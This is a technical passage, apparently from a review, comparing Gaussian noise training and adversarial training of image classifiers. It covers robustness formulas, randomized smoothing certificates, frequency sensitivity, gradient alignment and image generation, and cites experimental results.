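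Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images: an ordinary network, a noise-trained one, and a publicly released one trained against L-infinity attacks. The other two, one ordinary and one noise-trained, classified ImageNet images. For the noise-trained networks, each training image had a random noise level between 0 and 0.4. For every test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and multiplied it by 2.33 to predict the distance to the nearest error. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD, up to a distance of 1.

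Most of the measured distances, which were medians over groups of 50 images, were close to the predictions, but single images could behave differently. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error of that class at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, while an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024. A flat boundary at 0.024 would put 38% of the noisy copies in the wrong class. Either noise also often produced the class found by the second attack, or that error sat in a thin region that noise seldom hits.

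On average, both training methods raised the noise level that a network tolerates and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training raised the tolerated noise more, and adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the formula, with its errors further away than its noise tolerance predicted. This can happen when an image has boundaries on several sides. One flat boundary that causes 1% errors lies 2.33σ from the image, but ten boundaries in different directions that cause 0.1% each lie 3.09σ away. An attack finds only the closest boundary, so adversarial training may push that one back until many others are about as close.

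For noisy images, a version of the formula follows from a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. Ford and colleagues found that all five networks were close to the limit, and concluded that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves robustness to small perturbations mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. However, the theorem doesn't set this limit for the clean image itself.

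They also found an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small L-infinity attacks but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). The gap was larger when random pixels were turned black (pepper noise), at 27.5% against 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, turning each pixel black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to a pixel, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and with a threshold of 0.5 and σ = 0.3 it would turn about 5% of black pixels white. Noise training would not reward this defence, so the two methods need not lead to the same kind of network. Thresholding suits MNIST because its images are already nearly black and white, and it is much less useful for colour photographs.

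*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) measured how a network's activations vary when its images change, then injected noise with the same covariance into the network. Covariances from images with Gaussian noise gave about as much adversarial robustness as covariances from adversarial images, though slightly less against small white-box attacks, which have access to the network's gradients. Covariances from other image changes, such as natural ones, gave less robustness than either. Gaussian noise and attacks therefore seem to disturb a network's activations in overlapping directions. This supports a common cause, but the experiment did not compare the two training methods.

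### What a smoothed classifier guarantees

The flat-boundary formula reappears as a guarantee for smoothed classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a version that takes a vote: it returns the class that a base network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. Let p_A be the probability of that class over the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. They proved that the vote stays the same for every perturbation with L2 length below

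R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and the base network gives 99% of the noisy copies the same class, then p_B is at most 1% and R is at least 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If the top class got 80% of the copies and p_B were 20%, R would be only 0.42. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within radius 1.0 for 37% of the test images, while the classifier was right on 57% without an attack. They estimated the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies per image, and each guarantee had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

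The guarantee is for the L2 norm because Gaussian noise with equal variance in every pixel is the same in every direction. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ. Among all base networks with the observed p_A, the one that loses the most probability from this move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its loss depends only on how much the old and new clouds overlap, which in turn depends only on the Euclidean length of δ compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the guarantee is tight, since for any δ longer than R, some base network with the same p_A and p_B changes its vote.

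The L2 guarantee implies only a weak L-infinity guarantee. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.003 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.16, so the guarantee in the example covers only L-infinity attacks of less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

The theorem is very general because it assumes nothing about the base network except its predictions on noisy copies, but for the same reason its guarantee covers only the vote. The base network could misclassify the clean image or have an erratic gradient there, and the guarantee would still hold. Noise training makes a network accurate on noisy copies, which the vote requires, and adversarial training can add to this. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey of the field, combining adversarial training with Gaussian smoothing gave larger guaranteed L2 radii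 than earlier methods. The combination would have added little if noise training already did everything that adversarial training does.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained the same 18-layer network with each method on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. They tested the networks on 15 common corruptions, such as blur, fog, JPEG compression and random noise, each at five levels of severity. For each method, they chose the σ or ε that gave the best accuracy on corrupted images.

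| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

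Adversarial training beat plain noise training on both datasets, but it did worse than noise training with half of the images left clean. The comparison also favours noise training, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions and two others are similar to it. The results also depend heavily on tuning. The best L-infinity attack size on CIFAR-10 was only 1/255. At 8/255, the size most researchers use, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

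Kireev and colleagues also trained a network with a direct penalty on the loss gradient, again tuning its strength. It helped much less than either method, and they concluded that the penalty could not explain the gains of both. This counts against a shared gradient penalty as the cause of the robustness, since the two methods reduce to this penalty only in the limit of small perturbations. The implication for alignment is less clear. A plain penalty did well in Srinivas and Fleuret's CIFAR-100 experiment, so it may improve gradients without much improving robustness to corruptions.

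Kireev and colleagues attributed the weakness of plain noise training to what they called σ-overfitting. They measured each network's average loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. For the network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss dipped to its minimum at a noise level just below 0.05, so the network did worse on cleaner images than on images with the noise level used in training. The adversarially trained network showed no such dip, and the network trained with noise on half of its images largely avoided it.

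On ImageNet-100 the effect was stronger. With noise on every image, the best level tested was the smallest, 0.001, and even this slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Adding noise to half of the images did not fully solve the problem. The loss still had a peak near σ = 0.2, about 1.6 times as high as the loss at σ = 0.45.

The cause is the length of a Gaussian noise vector, which is close to σ√d. At σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 that is 2.77, and the length varies by only about 0.035. The chance of drawing a vector even half as long is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. The noise loss at a single level is therefore an average over a thin shell around each training image, and training never samples the space between the shell and the image. The best attack size in the same experiments was 0.1, so adversarial training worked almost entirely in the region that noise training did not sample. Along a single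 direction, the noise and attack sizes were much closer, since the equal-shift rule gives ε = 0.12 for σ = 0.05.

The shell would matter little if the network were nearly linear inside it, since a linear function's average over a shell equals its value at the centre. But a network can detect noise from the differences between neighbouring pixels, and so treat clean and noisy images differently. Take the teapot picture t from the first section and add the term b(x)(t·x) to the "cat" logit, where b(x) is 1 for images without noise and 0 for images with noise near the training level. The noise loss stays the same, but the "cat" gradient at every clean image now contains a teapot. Adversarial training would penalise this term wherever it hurt the classification of clean images, because it trains on the worst case over all perturbations up to size ε, including zero.

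Gradient pictures usually come from clean images, where a network with σ-overfitting may have a worse gradient than at the noisy images it was trained on. The comparison proposed earlier adds no noise at test time, so it tests plain noise training on clean images, which the training left out. Kaur and colleagues' smoothed classifiers use noisy copies, the kind of image that their networks had trained on. Kireev and colleagues measured losses and accuracies, not gradients, so the effect on alignment is a prediction. Smilkov and colleagues did see clearer gradients at clean images after noise training, which suggests that the gap between noisy and clean images does not always ruin them.

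"Noise training" therefore covers several procedures, and they differ in how much they teach a network about clean images:

- Noise of one level on every image leaves the clean images out entirely.
- *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) uses a tuned noise level on half of each batch, to keep accuracy on clean images high.
- Ford and colleagues drew a random level for each image, so some of their training images were almost clean.
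- *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* also draws random levels, and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for a clean image and its noisy copies differ.

The last of these papers reports gains of 4.2 to 18.4% over adversarial training and other methods on noise corruptions, in tests that did not include Gaussian noise. For small noise, the paper's penalty reduces to the Gauss–Newton term from the linear-expansion argument, so it strengthens the part of the noise loss that comes closest to being shared by the two methods.

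*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies both the noise level and the share of noisy CIFAR-10 training images. Adding noise to as few as 5% of the training images greatly lowered the loss on noisy test images. Training with noise of σ = 0.5 raised the loss on clean test images, especially when many of the training images were noisy. The experiment did not include adversarial training.

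*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, treats both methods as minimising an average loss over a distribution of perturbations. Noise training fixes the distribution in advance, whereas adversarial methods choose it to make the loss high. The thesis reports that random noise is effective, but that choosing the distribution gives larger gains. The two methods can give different robustness within this shared framework because the distribution determines which part of the space around an image the training covers.

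### High and low frequencies

Comparing which corruptions two networks succeed and fail on is a more useful test of whether they are robust for the same reason than comparing their average accuracy over many corruptions, which depends too much on tuning. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that networks trained with Gaussian noise and adversarially trained networks often succeed and fail on the same corruptions, and that the frequency content of a corruption predicts much of this pattern.

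Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly, as lighting does, and high-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels, as fine texture does. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. In the linear problem, noise training and L2 adversarial training shrank the weights of low-variance features most. If each wave counts as a feature, both methods should keep most of the weight on low frequencies and remove most of the weight on high frequencies.

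Yin and colleagues compared the two methods by adding one wave at a time, with L2 length 4, to CIFAR-10 test images and recording the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made the networks far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. When the images instead received random noise of L2 length 8 containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

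Results on the common corruptions benchmark were similar. The noise level here was a random value up to 0.1 for each training batch or image, and the percentages are averages over the five severities.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
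| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| All corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Both methods did worse than ordinary training on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly change the low frequencies, and better on noise, blur and pixelation, which change more of the high frequencies. This agreement is the best evidence in these experiments that the two methods have something in common, especially because the networks were trained quite differently, one with noise of the same strength in every direction and the other with L-infinity attacks.

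The two methods differ most in the contrast row. The noise-trained network lost 37 percentage points from its accuracy on clean images, and the adversarially trained one lost 10. At the most severe contrast reduction, Ford and colleagues measured 19% accuracy after noise training and 55% after adversarial training, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. The size of the perturbations may be part of the reason. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 should make a network ignore faint patterns, and lowering the contrast makes every pattern faint. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255, or 0.031, which would leave more of these patterns usable. Consistent with this, Ford and colleagues found that accuracy on reduced contrast fell from 59% to 42% when they raised the limit on the noise level from 0.1 to 0.4.

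The adversarially trained networks in the two papers have almost identical results and were presumably the same network, so the papers are not independent evidence about adversarial training. Their ordinary networks differ, averaging 92% accuracy on reduced contrast in one paper and 82% in the other. How much adversarial training hurts accuracy on reduced contrast therefore depends on which ordinary network it is compared with, but its advantage over noise training is about the same in both papers.

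Frequency does not explain everything either. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, though it should have risen if only the frequencies mattered. They suggested that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs carry much of their information in the low ones.

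These results bear on gradients because a small wave changes a classifier's output, to first order, by the wave's size times the matching Fourier coefficient of the input gradient. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) therefore used the Fourier transform of the gradient to measure sensitivity. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. So a network that tolerates high-frequency waves should have a gradient with little high-frequency content.

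Yin and colleagues proposed that this is why adversarially trained networks have meaningful gradients. Attacks on their ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while attacks on the adversarially trained one were mostly low-frequency, as photographs are. They pointed out that feature visualisation, which draws pictures of what a network responds to, also gives more recognisable results when it favours low frequencies. If they are right, the same explanation should apply to noise training, which produced a similar frequency pattern.

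Yin and colleagues' experiments also show why reduced sensitivity to high frequencies can only be part of the explanation. They put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of an ordinary network. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 83.0%, about the same as the noise-trained network's, and it also lost accuracy on fog and contrast. The network's gradient passes back through the same filter, so it contains no high frequencies. Yet Yin and colleagues expected an attacker to find errors easily among the remaining low frequencies, and nothing in the filter makes the gradient follow the object in the image. Filtering the high frequencies out of random noise leaves smooth blotches, so a gradient that looks like a dog must also have the right low frequencies in the right places.

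## Noise-trained ImageNet networks that draw the target class

Frequency tests count errors, so they don't show whether a noise-trained network's gradient puts the parts of a dog in the right places. Kaur and colleagues tested this directly by repeating Santurkar and colleagues' image-generation experiments with a network trained without adversarial examples. They used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, which Cohen and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 for their work on robustness guarantees. Following its gradients towards a chosen class produced pictures with recognisable features of that class. An adversarially trained network's gradients did the same, while an ordinary network's gradients only made the starting photograph grainier.

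### Three hundred steps towards a class

The procedure starts from a photograph x₀ and a target class t. Write f_t for the logit of that class. The aim is to find the image x that makes

E[ f_t(x + v) ], with v drawn from N(0, σ²I),

as large as possible while staying within an L2 distance of 40 from x₀. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw 20 noise vectors with σ = 0.5 and add each one to the current image.
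2. Compute the gradient of the target logit at each of the 20 noisy copies, and average the 20 gradients.
3. Move the current image, without the noise, a distance of 0.7 in the direction of the average.
4. If the image is now more than 40 from x₀, pull it back to a distance of 40.

Kaur and colleagues took 300 such steps. For the ordinary network they used longer steps, of 2.8, and no noise.

A change of length 40, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is easily visible, although the noise vectors are almost five times as long. The network's smoothed classifier has no robustness guarantee for any image at a radius of 2 or more, so a change of 40 is far outside any guarantee. The pictures therefore depend on how the classifier behaves much further from real photographs than its measured robustness extends.

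In a second experiment, Kaur and colleagues started from a random image instead of a photograph, using the same method as Santurkar and colleagues. The results looked like members of the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues compare the three networks only through side-by-side pictures. They chose the starting images and target classes at random, which reduces the risk that they picked flattering examples. But they gave no Inception Score or other measurement, so these experiments do not show whether the noise-trained network drew better or worse than the adversarially trained one. All the smoothed classifiers also used the same architecture. If convolutional networks already tend to have object-like gradients, the pictures alone cannot separate that tendency from the effect of noise.

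### Why they followed the logit

Santurkar and colleagues had lowered the cross-entropy loss for the target class. Kaur and colleagues tried this too, with the loss of the smoothed classifier,

−log E[ p_t(x + v) ],

and found that raising the average logit gave pictures that resembled the target class more closely. The logit also has a technical advantage. A few noisy copies give an estimate of its average gradient that is correct on average, whereas the loss contains the logarithm of an average, for which they knew of no unbiased estimate. They didn't explain why the pictures were better, but the two objectives differ in ways that could matter.

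One difference is that the logit objective weights all 20 noisy copies equally, while the loss weights each copy by the probability the network assigns to the target class for that copy. At the start, these probabilities are tiny and vary widely. If the probability is 1% for one copy and 0.01% for the other 19, the first copy has 84% of the weight, and most of the averaging is lost. This is probably a minor factor, though, because pictures made with a single copy per step were only slightly less developed.

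The other difference seems more important. For a single copy, the gradient that lowers the loss is

∇log p_t = ∇f_t − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ,

so it subtracts the features of whichever classes the network currently believes in. Early on, this erases the starting object as well as adding the target. Once the target class has nearly all the probability, the two terms almost cancel, and what remains is mainly the difference between the target and its closest rivals. If the target is a terrier, most of the later steps might go into telling it apart from similar breeds. The logit gradient has no such subtraction, so it keeps adding whatever the network associates with terriers.

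This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's interpretation of a logit as the logarithm of a density over images of a class. Under this interpretation, increasing the logit makes an image more typical of the class, including in whatever makes such images look natural, while increasing the log-probability only makes it easier to distinguish from other classes.

However, training leaves the logit free, as the teapot example showed. Two classifiers with identical predictions and guarantees could therefore produce entirely different images under this procedure. The good results show that a real noise-trained network has sensible logits, but robustness alone can't explain why. In this respect, the less attractive images from the cross-entropy loss are better evidence about the classifier itself.

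### More noise gives larger features

Kaur and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, using the same σ for the noisy copies. The procedure tended to scatter features of the target class over the image at σ = 0.25 and to draw a single coherent object at σ = 1.0.

They offer no explanation, but a small calculation suggests one. Consider a square pattern k pixels wide that changes every colour value by 0.1. Its Euclidean length is 0.1 × k√3, and the noise along its direction has standard deviation σ. For its length to equal five standard deviations of the noise, the pattern must be about 7 pixels wide at σ = 0.25 and about 29 pixels wide at σ = 1.0. A network that has to classify very noisy images cannot rely on small or faint details, so its gradient should mostly contain large structures. In the linear problem, noise training suppressed low-variance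 features for a similar reason.

The network that drew the most coherent objects was also the least accurate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with no attack, the ImageNet accuracy of the smoothed classifiers built on these networks fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. The adversarially trained network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images had a similar accuracy of 45%.

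Raising σ in the experiment made the training images noisier and also widened the average at test time, and either change could have produced the larger features. Training one network at σ = 0.5 and varying only the test-time noise would have separated the two effects.

### Adding an attack to the noise

If alignment comes from robustness, a more robust network should produce better images of the target class. Kaur and colleagues could test this with SmoothAdv, a method Salman and colleagues had just published that uses adversarial training to make smoothed classifiers more robust.

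SmoothAdv is adversarial training that attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the network itself. It adds Gaussian noise vectors to copies of an image, averages the network's probabilities over the noisy copies, and moves the image by up to an L2 distance ε to lower the average probability of the correct class. It then adds the same noise vectors to the attacked image, so the network trains on images that contain both an attack and the full Gaussian noise.

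The order of averaging and taking the logarithm also matters here. An attack on the average of the losses, rather than the loss of the average probability, searches for an image whose noisy copies individually fool the network. Cohen and colleagues had tried this attack and found it ineffective against their smoothed classifiers.

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images for which the smoothed classifier was right and had a guarantee at the stated L2 radius. The SmoothAdv network used ε = 1.

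| Training | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv's accuracy was three percentage points lower than the noise-trained network's without an attack and eight points higher at radius 1.5. When Salman and colleagues chose the best settings for each radius, SmoothAdv reached 28% at radius 2, compared with 19% for noise training. Kaur and colleagues compared images from SmoothAdv and noise-trained networks at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 and saw no large difference in quality. They used the noise-trained network for their main figures to show that alignment can arise without any adversarial training.

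A clear gain in guaranteed robustness had little or no visible effect on the pictures, whereas changing σ had an obvious effect. This counts against the idea that alignment simply increases with robustness. Alignment may stop improving beyond a moderate level of robustness, or it may depend mainly on the scale of the training noise, which SmoothAdv does not change. The pictures may also have differed in ways that people missed when comparing them by eye.

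The result is ambiguous about whether noise and attacks share a cause. Adding an attack to strong noise changed little, as it should if both act on gradients in the same way. But it would also have changed little if the noise caused nearly all of the alignment and the attack had a separate effect too small to see.

Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base network, with and without added noise. Both gave noticeably lower guaranteed accuracy than SmoothAdv. So training a network to resist attacks on itself doesn't fully prepare it to classify noisy copies of an image. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which the two methods' robustness only partly matched.

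The attack did help in a related task, where measurements are available. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing it in many small steps. A classifier's gradient can steer these steps towards a class. The classifier then has to work on partly denoised images, so its designers train it on images with a random amount of noise and tell it the amount. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, compared such a classifier with one that they also trained adversarially. For each training image, they added the noise first and then ran an attack, stopping as soon as it fooled the classifier.

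They used both classifiers to steer the same diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels. Precision estimates how many generated images look like real ones, and recall estimates how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
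| Noise and adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

The noise-trained classifier accounted for almost all of the improvement in the Fréchet distance and two thirds of the gain in precision. Adversarial training added the rest but somewhat reduced variety. Kawar and colleagues also showed people pairs of images made with the same class and random seed, and the raters clearly preferred those from the adversarially trained classifier. That survey is useful because, as they point out, classifier guidance may improve the automatic scores partly by fooling the network that computes them. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses the same method, training its guidance classifier against PGD attacks.

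The two noise-trained networks were in different situations, despite the apparent conflict with Kaur and colleagues' result. A classifier that is told the noise level can learn a separate behaviour for each level, so on clean images it can act as an ordinary network, with an ordinary network's gradients. Kawar and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they raised the probability of a target class on clean images. The noise-trained classifier produced more of the grainy patterns typical of adversarial examples, while the adversarially trained one produced changes that looked more like the class. Kaur and colleagues trained their network on images at a single noise level and used the same level when they computed the gradients.

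### Did training or averaging draw the pictures?

Kaur and colleagues changed an ordinary classifier in two ways, adding noise in training and averaging at test time. They reported two of the four possible combinations.

| | No noise at test time | Gradients averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Grainy photograph | Not tested |
| Noise training | Not tested | Target class appears |

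Their series of pictures for different noise levels includes a column for σ = 0, but that column shows an ordinary network without averaging. The missing control is an ordinary network with the same averaging as the noise-trained one. If it drew the target class, noise training would be unnecessary for that result. If it drew static, averaging alone would not be enough, although it might still contribute.

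Kaur and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies per step between 1 and 75. They saw no large difference beyond 20 copies. With one copy the pictures lost only some detail (a terrier had fewer ears), which points to training as the cause. Pang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory. They explain these pictures using the noise loss alone, with no averaging at test time, but don't claim that their explanation is conclusive.

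The one-copy run still averages gradients along its path. The image takes at least 57 steps to reach a distance of 40. After that, each correction back to the limit shrinks the accumulated change by at most 1.7%, so old steps fade slowly. The final change is equivalent to an average of more than 100 gradients, each computed with fresh noise. When Smilkov and colleagues averaged gradients at a single image, they found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. By that standard, the one-copy run was already fully averaged, so the test could hardly have given a different result.

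Salman and colleagues' attacks show that the number of noisy copies matters when averaging along the path cannot make up for having too few. They were looking for the smoothed classifier's nearest error, which requires an accurate direction within a small distance. An attack with one noisy copy did worse than one that ignored the smoothing. The attacks became stronger as the number of copies rose to 128, then stopped improving.

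A fact that Salman and colleagues used for a different purpose helps to predict the result of the missing control. Write F_t(x) for the network's probability for class t. The gradient of the smoothed probability has two equal forms:

E[ ∇F_t(x + v) ] = E[ v F_t(x + v) ] / σ².

The left side averages the network's gradients. The right side averages the noise vectors, giving more weight to those that made the network more confident in class t, and contains no gradient of the network. This identity, Stein's lemma, holds even for a network that returns only a class name.

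The smoothed gradient therefore depends only on how the network classifies noisy images, and noise training improves that classification. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary network probably misclassifies most noisy copies, so the weights would have little to do with the target class. Averaging more copies would then only give a more accurate estimate of an uninformative gradient. At a small σ, an ordinary network still classifies the noisy copies correctly, so averaging alone could work quite well.

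(The right side is of little use for making pictures. Each noise vector divided by σ² has a length of about 776 at σ = 0.5, while the gradient of a smoothed probability is never longer than 0.8. When the target probability is one half, it would take roughly 470,000 copies to bring the error down to the size of the largest possible gradient. Salman and colleagues found that attacks based on this form were weak, and suspected that its variance was too high.)

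SmoothGrad, by Smilkov and colleagues, comes closest to the missing control because it averages the logit gradients of an ordinary network in the same way. Their gradient maps became clearer with either averaging or noise training alone, so both causes are real, at least for a single gradient image.

Their test-time noise was only 10 to 20% of the pixel range, though, compared with 50% for Kaur and colleagues' main network, and the best level varied from image to image. At noise levels where averaging an ordinary network's gradients is known to help, the network can presumably still classify most of the noisy copies correctly.

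The way Smilkov and colleagues displayed their maps also limits the comparison. For ImageNet, they showed the absolute value of the gradient, because this gave clearer pictures, and capped the largest values. An absolute value shows where the gradient is strong but not whether a pixel should become lighter or darker. A map can therefore outline a gazelle even if a step along the gradient wouldn't make the image look more like one. Drawing a target class requires the right signs at every step, so clean maps from an ordinary network don't imply that it would draw the target class.

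Strong noise also pushes pixel values outside the valid range. At σ = 0.5, about a third of the noisy values of a mid-grey pixel fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as do half of those of a black or white pixel. Noise training teaches a network to handle such values, but ordinary training never includes them. *AdaptGrad* (2024), which modifies SmoothGrad, estimates that they cause up to 12.62% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps. This is another reason to expect the missing control to fail at Kaur and colleagues' noise level, and to run it at several lower levels as well.

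The untested combination in the table's lower row, a noise-trained network without test-time noise, is the fair comparison with adversarial training. By Stein's lemma, the gradient of a smoothed classifier can be informative even if the network's own gradient at the clean image is erratic. If the noise-trained network failed to draw the target class without test-time noise, its resemblance to an adversarially trained one would come from averaging over noise. Smilkov and colleagues' maps improved after noise training even without averaging, which suggests that the network would not fail completely.

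## Four training methods measured against one diffusion model

Kaur and colleagues judged their pictures by eye and computed every gradient of a noise-trained network at noisy copies of the image. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks with noise, adversarial attacks and two direct penalties, and scored all the input gradients with the same automatic measure. They explain their results with one property, off-manifold robustness, so their paper is the most direct case for a single mechanism.

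An earlier paper, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt et al., 2023), reported that people find gradient-based explanations of a network's decisions more meaningful when the explanations lie closer to the data manifold. SmoothGrad averaging and adversarial training both brought the explanations closer. SmoothGrad adds noise only at test time, so the result doesn't cover noise training. Sebastian Bordt also co-wrote the later paper, so the two are not independent.

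### Changes along the manifold and away from it

At each image x on the data manifold, the tangent space is the set of directions in which one can move a short way without leaving the manifold. Any small change u to the image splits into a part u_on in the tangent space and a part u_off perpendicular to it. For one output f of a classifier, Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of its response to noise comes from the perpendicular part:

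ρ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ], with u drawn from N(0, σ²I).

A classifier with a small ρ is off-manifold robust. The theorem is that, as σ goes to zero, ρ approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. The proof has three steps and uses g for the gradient of f at x and g_off for the part of g perpendicular to the manifold.

1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u, and the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖².
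2. The perpendicular part of the noise changes the output by g·u_off, which equals g_off·u, so the average square is σ²‖g_off‖².
3. Dividing the two gives ρ = ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖².

For example, if the manifold runs along the first axis of a plane and g = (3, 4), then ρ = 16/25 = 0.64.

The proof holds for any differentiable function and any division of the space into two perpendicular parts, so it does not depend on natural images, training or manifolds. In the limit of small noise, off-manifold robustness and having gradients along the manifold are therefore the same property, so the first cannot cause the second. A causal explanation still has to show why training produces this property and why gradients that have it look meaningful.

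For larger noise, Srinivas and colleagues note that the result needs assumptions about the manifold's curvature, and they expect image manifolds to be fairly smooth. The classifier's output must also be nearly linear over the distance the noise covers. A fine ripple like the one in the first section can make the gradient point off the manifold while hardly changing the output, so the classifier would still pass any test with perturbations of ordinary size.

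### What an ideal classifier's gradient leaves out

The ideal classifier, which they call the Bayes optimal classifier, gives the true class probabilities. When all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives its gradient as

∇log p(y = i | x) = ∇log p(x | y = i) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) ∇log p(x | y = j).

Every term on the right is a class score. Srinivas and colleagues take each class score to lie along the manifold, because the class densities define the manifold. A weighted sum of vectors in the tangent space is also in the tangent space, so the ideal gradient lies along the manifold.

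This step works if all the classes share one manifold. Suppose instead that the images of one class lie on the line x₂ = 0 and those of the other on the line x₂ = 1, with the same distribution along x₁ and a little Gaussian blur around each line. The ideal classifier then uses only x₂, and its gradient is perpendicular to both lines. Nobody knows whether photographs of cats and trucks share one manifold.

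Part of the ideal gradient also cancels. In a set of cat and dog photographs with varied backgrounds, the background carries no information about the label. They call such pixels the distractor and the rest the signal. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels in each image whose removal leaves the remaining pixels statistically independent of the label. If every class has the same score d on the distractor pixels, the ideal gradient there is d − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) d, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one. The ideal gradient is therefore zero on the background, while the score of the whole image is not. From this they conjecture that a classifier's gradients look aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that carries information about the class.

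The cancellation also requires the distractor to be independent of the signal, which their definition doesn't guarantee. For example, the object and background in an image might each be black or white at random, with the label recording whether they match. The background alone is uninformative about the label, so it could count as a distractor, but an ideal classifier has to use it.

Some datasets have no distractor. Ordinary MNIST images show a digit on an empty background, and in a dataset with many varied classes the background usually helps identify the class. To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues built 56 × 28 pixel images with an MNIST digit in one half and the letter "A" in the other, choosing the sides at random. The letter is in every image, so it belongs to the data manifold but carries no information about the digit. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another with L2 adversarial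 attacks, then added noise to the digit or the letter and compared the effects.

The ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit. This difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network, whose gradients also looked aligned. This supports distinguishing the data manifold from the signal manifold for adversarial training. The experiment did not include a noise-trained network, though the same images could have cleanly tested whether noise training also makes a network ignore the letter.

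### Why unneeded directions go flat first

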